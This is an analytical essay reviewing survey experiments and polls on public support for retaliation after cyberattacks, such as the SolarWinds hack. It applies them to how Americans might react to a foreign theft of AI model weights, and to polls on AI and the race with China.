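Kreps and Das (2017), in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, recruited 2,000 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read one of 16 versions of a story about a Russian cyberattack. The hackers drained money from several banks in half the versions and caused deadly meltdowns at nuclear power plants in the other half. The versions also differed in the scale of the harm, how sure intelligence officials were that Russia was involved, and whether both parties accepted that finding.

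Deaths raised support for airstrikes by about 32 percentage points. Since about a third of all participants supported airstrikes, support must have been roughly 18% after the bank theft and 50% after the meltdowns. But deaths made no difference to support for sanctions or for a similar cyberattack on Russia. Across all versions, 90% of Democrats, 81% of Republicans and 76% of independents supported sanctions.

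A theft of model weights is more like the bank theft than the meltdowns, so on this evidence most Americans would support sanctions in response but oppose airstrikes. The reaction may be milder than it was to the bank theft, because ordinary people lost their savings in that scenario, while copying a model takes nothing directly from the public.

The amount of harm mattered surprisingly little. Raising the bank losses from $3 billion to $30 billion, or the deaths from hundreds to thousands, added less than 4 points to support for airstrikes, which could have been chance. If people react more to the kind of harm than to the amount, a precise estimate of the loss may do little to alarm them. For example, proof that a thief had gained ten months instead of three might persuade more legislators without worrying many more voters.

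Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, tried to make the story more realistic. In October 2018 they showed professionally made television news reports to people in the United States, Britain and Israel. The main experiment had 1,848 participants, divided into five groups. One group saw a report in which hackers derailed a train and killed seven passengers. Another saw hackers steal tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Two more groups saw reports of conventional attacks with the same results, and the fifth saw no report.

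Support for military retaliation was lowest after the hackers stole money, about 0.4 points lower on a six-point scale than after the deadly conventional attack. But British and Israeli participants accounted for most of the difference. Among the 607 Americans, support hardly varied with the type of attack. The 32-point effect is therefore a less certain guide to American opinion, though the two experiments are not directly comparable. Shandler and colleagues combined support for several kinds of cyber and missile strikes into one score, and the train crash in their scenario killed far fewer people than the meltdowns in the other experiment.

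Every report, including the one about stolen money, left viewers angrier and more anxious than people who had seen nothing. Anger explained a substantial part of the link between watching a report of an attack and wanting to retaliate, whereas anxiety and the sense of being under threat did not. People might therefore demand punishment for a theft that angered them even if it did not frighten them. It is harder to predict how angry they would be about a theft from a rich AI company.

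The people who saw no report supported retaliation about as strongly as those who had watched a report of a deadly attack. A follow-up experiment with 737 people explained this by showing that people imagined many deaths when asked about an attack that nobody had described to them. A poll about "cyberattacks" in general may therefore measure how people feel about an attack that kills many people.

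In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of each attack to separate their effects. They found that Americans favoured responding to a cyberattack in kind, and that support for going further grew as damage and deaths mounted. According to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022), they found no clear threshold between severe attacks and lesser ones. By contrast, Shandler and colleagues concluded that a cyberattack has to kill before people react as they would to conventional terrorism. If support rises gradually, a theft could provoke a moderate reaction without any deaths. But a response in kind to a stolen model would be another covert theft, which the public would probably never hear about.

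### Hacking compared with physical attack

In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider describe an experiment with almost 1,100 Americans that varied the weapon used in a hypothetical attack but kept the consequences the same. When a cyberattack killed thousands of people, 42% supported airstrikes in response, compared with 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear attack.

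The size of that gap is uncertain. Slides by Schneider (2018), apparently about the same experiment, list nine scenarios. If similar numbers of people read each one, each group had only about 120 people, and the true difference between the cyber and conventional attacks could be from almost nothing to about 25 points. The direction is more reliable, since Shandler and colleagues also found less support for retaliation after cyberattacks overall than after conventional ones.

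Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may be unable to picture a cyberattack as deadly as the attacks of September 2001, or may find an attack without bombs less terrifying. If they are right, the public might be more alarmed by a foreign agent who carried model weights out of a data centre on a disk than by hackers who copied them from abroad, even though the loss would be the same.

### Doubt about the culprit and late discovery

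The experiments differ on how much certainty about the culprit matters. Kreps and Das found that it made no appreciable difference whether officials said Russia was "probably" or "almost certainly" involved. But Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, surveyed 2,025 Americans and found that support for retaliation fell when the culprit was less certain. The effect depended on the suspect, as people gave allies the benefit of the doubt more readily than they did rivals.

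One possible explanation is that participants in the earlier experiment did not notice the difference between two fairly confident phrases that intelligence analysts use for quite different probabilities. An official who accused China of stealing a model could probably use cautious wording without losing much public support, especially since Americans already see China as a rival. The official would presumably lose much more support by admitting that nobody knew who had done it.

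When both parties in the story backed the finding, support for sanctions, a cyberattack and airstrikes each rose by about 6 points. This is some reason to count an attribution as clear only if the government's main opponents accept it. But deaths raised support for airstrikes more than five times as much.

Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, argue that the secrecy of an attack affects support for retaliation more than the weapon or the damage does. Their experiment varied the type of attack, its effects, how long it took to discover and how certain it was who did it. Late discovery and doubtful attribution both reduced support for retaliation. They had the same effect for physical attacks, and the scale of the damage made no difference.

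This would also help explain why people react less to hacking, since hackers often go unnoticed for months and are hard to identify. The agent with the disk might then cause no more alarm than the hackers if both thefts took a year to discover.

Late discovery of a model weight theft could be a serious obstacle to public alarm. The developer might have replaced the stolen model several times before discovering the theft, and officials would be asking people to get angry about something that happened long ago. They could make the news feel more current by showing that the thief was still using the model.

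### How people reacted to real hacks

A poll taken after the SolarWinds operation is the best check on these experiments, because Russian intelligence had actually stolen information and most people had seen no damage. In *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, Sukin and Hedgecock asked 2,500 Americans which response they most preferred. Of these, 42% chose sanctions, another 42% chose a retaliatory cyber or physical attack, 9% chose a public denunciation, and 6% chose no response.

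So 84% wanted at least sanctions, which fits the strong support for sanctions in the experiment on Russian cyberattacks. More than two thirds preferred an offensive response when asked about a hypothetical "physical, in-person attack" in which Russia's agents stole large amounts of personal information. That again suggests people take hacking less seriously than physical attacks, although the two questions also differed in what the thieves took and in whether the event was real.

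The studies can be compared roughly by the share of people who supported airstrikes or some other physical attack.

| What people were responding to | Support for a physical attack |
|---|---|
| Imagined theft from banks by hackers (Kreps and Das) | About 18% |
| The real SolarWinds operation (Sukin and Hedgecock) | About 19% |
| "Cyberattacks" in general, July 2021 (Leffel, in *Americans Recognize Cyber Threats, but Are Divided on Best Response*) | 41% |
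| Imagined cyberattack that killed thousands (Good Authority) | 42% |
| Imagined conventional attack that killed thousands (Good Authority) | 55% |

The figure for SolarWinds is the average of the 25% of men and 13% of women who chose a physical attack as their most preferred response. People in the other studies could support several responses, which tends to produce higher numbers. Even so, support for force was about as low for the real theft as for the hypothetical one. The general question, which described no specific attack, drew about as much support for force as a cyberattack that killed thousands, as one would expect if people imagine the worst when given no details.

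Only 48% of Americans said they had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about SolarWinds. A YouGov poll taken a week after the May 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline found that 85% knew about it, according to Leffel. The gap in awareness is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because people who had seen only a little news about SolarWinds were aware of it but aren't included in the 48%. But the pipeline attack stopped gasoline deliveries along the East Coast, while SolarWinds interrupted nothing that ordinary people used. A theft of weights would at first be more like SolarWinds in this respect.

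People who had seen more of the news were also more likely to want a retaliatory cyberattack (39%, versus 27% of those who had seen less). The coverage may have made them more hawkish, or hawkish people may follow such news more closely.

The theft of the government's personnel files in 2015 is a reason not to rely too heavily on these results. Based on the experiments, a theft with no known deaths and no formal accusation should have provoked a weak reaction, but politicians from both parties were angry, mostly with the agency that had lost the files. Surveys with questions only about how to treat the attacker cannot measure anger at the victim, and that anger seems to have mattered more for reorganisation.

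Salt Typhoon's theft of phone records provoked less anger, even though it also involved people's own data. People may find it harder to see what a spy would do with a list of their calls than with a file about their debts and health.

There is even less evidence of a public reaction to the official advisory of 8 September 2026 on the distillation of American models. A Politico poll came out about a week later, but the findings reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) concern the dangers of AI and the race with China, not copying. The technology press was still covering the subject on 18 September, when *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) discussed how hard it is to stop companies from buying other people's conversations with a model. Such coverage reaches readers who already follow the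 industry and does not show that the wider public was worried.

### Why general worry about AI is a poor predictor

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Differences in question wording may explain much of the range. In the October poll by AP-NORC, a research centre linked to the Associated Press, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). In the Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

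*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. These answers don't show how people would react to a stolen model. A foreign theft would not directly affect most people's jobs, and some of those who want AI to slow down might distrust a security response that helped American developers move faster.

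Worry about cyberattacks has been a poor predictor too. Kreps and Das cite a survey in which 94% of people considered cyberattacks a serious threat and 69% a very serious one. A few years later, fewer than half of Americans had seen more than a little news about SolarWinds. In a 2017 survey described by Leffel, 43% were most concerned about damage to infrastructure, 34% about stolen personal information and only 22% about stolen government secrets. Espionage seems to be one of the cyber threats that frighten people less.

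Another possible reason is that general concern about AI is probably closer to anxiety than to anger, and in the study of train attacks only anger helped to explain support for retaliation. Anxious people might still support tighter security. Snider and Canetti (2024) examined whether cyberattacks increase support for government surveillance, which is closer than retaliation to the domestic measures a theft might prompt. But surveillance powers usually go to existing agencies, so support for them would favour hardening over reorganisation.

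### What people think about China and AI

Some polls come closer to the subject of theft. In a Morning Consult survey of more than 2,000 registered voters, 76% thought it likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States (MacKenzie, *Poll*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the poll, campaigns on AI policy and had just held a panel on stolen weights and distillation. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute survey of 1,023 likely voters, two thirds put keeping powerful AI away from America's adversaries ahead of faster innovation, while 21% preferred innovation (AIPI, 2026).

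Those answers would probably help a politician who wanted stricter security at AI companies. But people's priorities change with the choice they are offered. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in March 2025 that most voters wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's progress, but that most chose safety over the lead when they had to pick one. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that a survey for a coalition of artists' groups found more support for AI guardrails than for leading China in technology. Respondents to Politico's poll were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind.

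Many Americans also doubt that their country has an AI lead to lose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June. It found that 12% thought the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was ahead. Another 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure.

In June, only about one American in eight believed the United States was ahead of China in AI, which could weaken the effect of an announcement that China had stolen the best American model. Officials might say that the theft had cut the American lead by three months, but people who think China is ahead might wonder why it needed to steal anything. Others might decide that China got ahead by theft, and become angrier.

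The importance people attach to the race also depends on their party and age. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The figure was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. A president who presented a theft mainly as a defeat in the race with China would therefore appeal more to Republicans and older people. Emphasising what a foreign intelligence service could do to Americans with the stolen model might reach more of the public.

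### Why the real reaction could differ

People in an experiment have to read or watch the story, and they usually answer within minutes, so the experiments do not show how long the reaction would last. After a real theft, many people would miss the news or see only a headline, and those who were alarmed might calm down before investigators named a culprit. The experiments could therefore overstate public alarm, though weeks of news coverage might produce more alarm than a short video.

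An experiment on model theft could fill some of these gaps. Researchers could tell some people that China had stolen a model's weights and others that it had distilled the model or stolen aircraft designs. They could also vary whether China took the weights from a private company or a government network. They could then ask people whom they blamed and whether they wanted sanctions, stricter rules or a new agency, and survey them again a month later to see how quickly their interest faded.

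Even a good experiment could not predict how politicians would describe a real theft. One sentence about bipartisan agreement moved support by 6 points, and months of argument on television could move it much further. But voters do not always follow their leaders. In December 2020, President Trump played down the SolarWinds hack while President-elect Biden promised to impose costs on those responsible, yet 43% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats preferred an offensive response. After a theft of weights, a president who wanted to protect trade talks might be able to limit public attention, but could not count on his own supporters to dismiss the theft.
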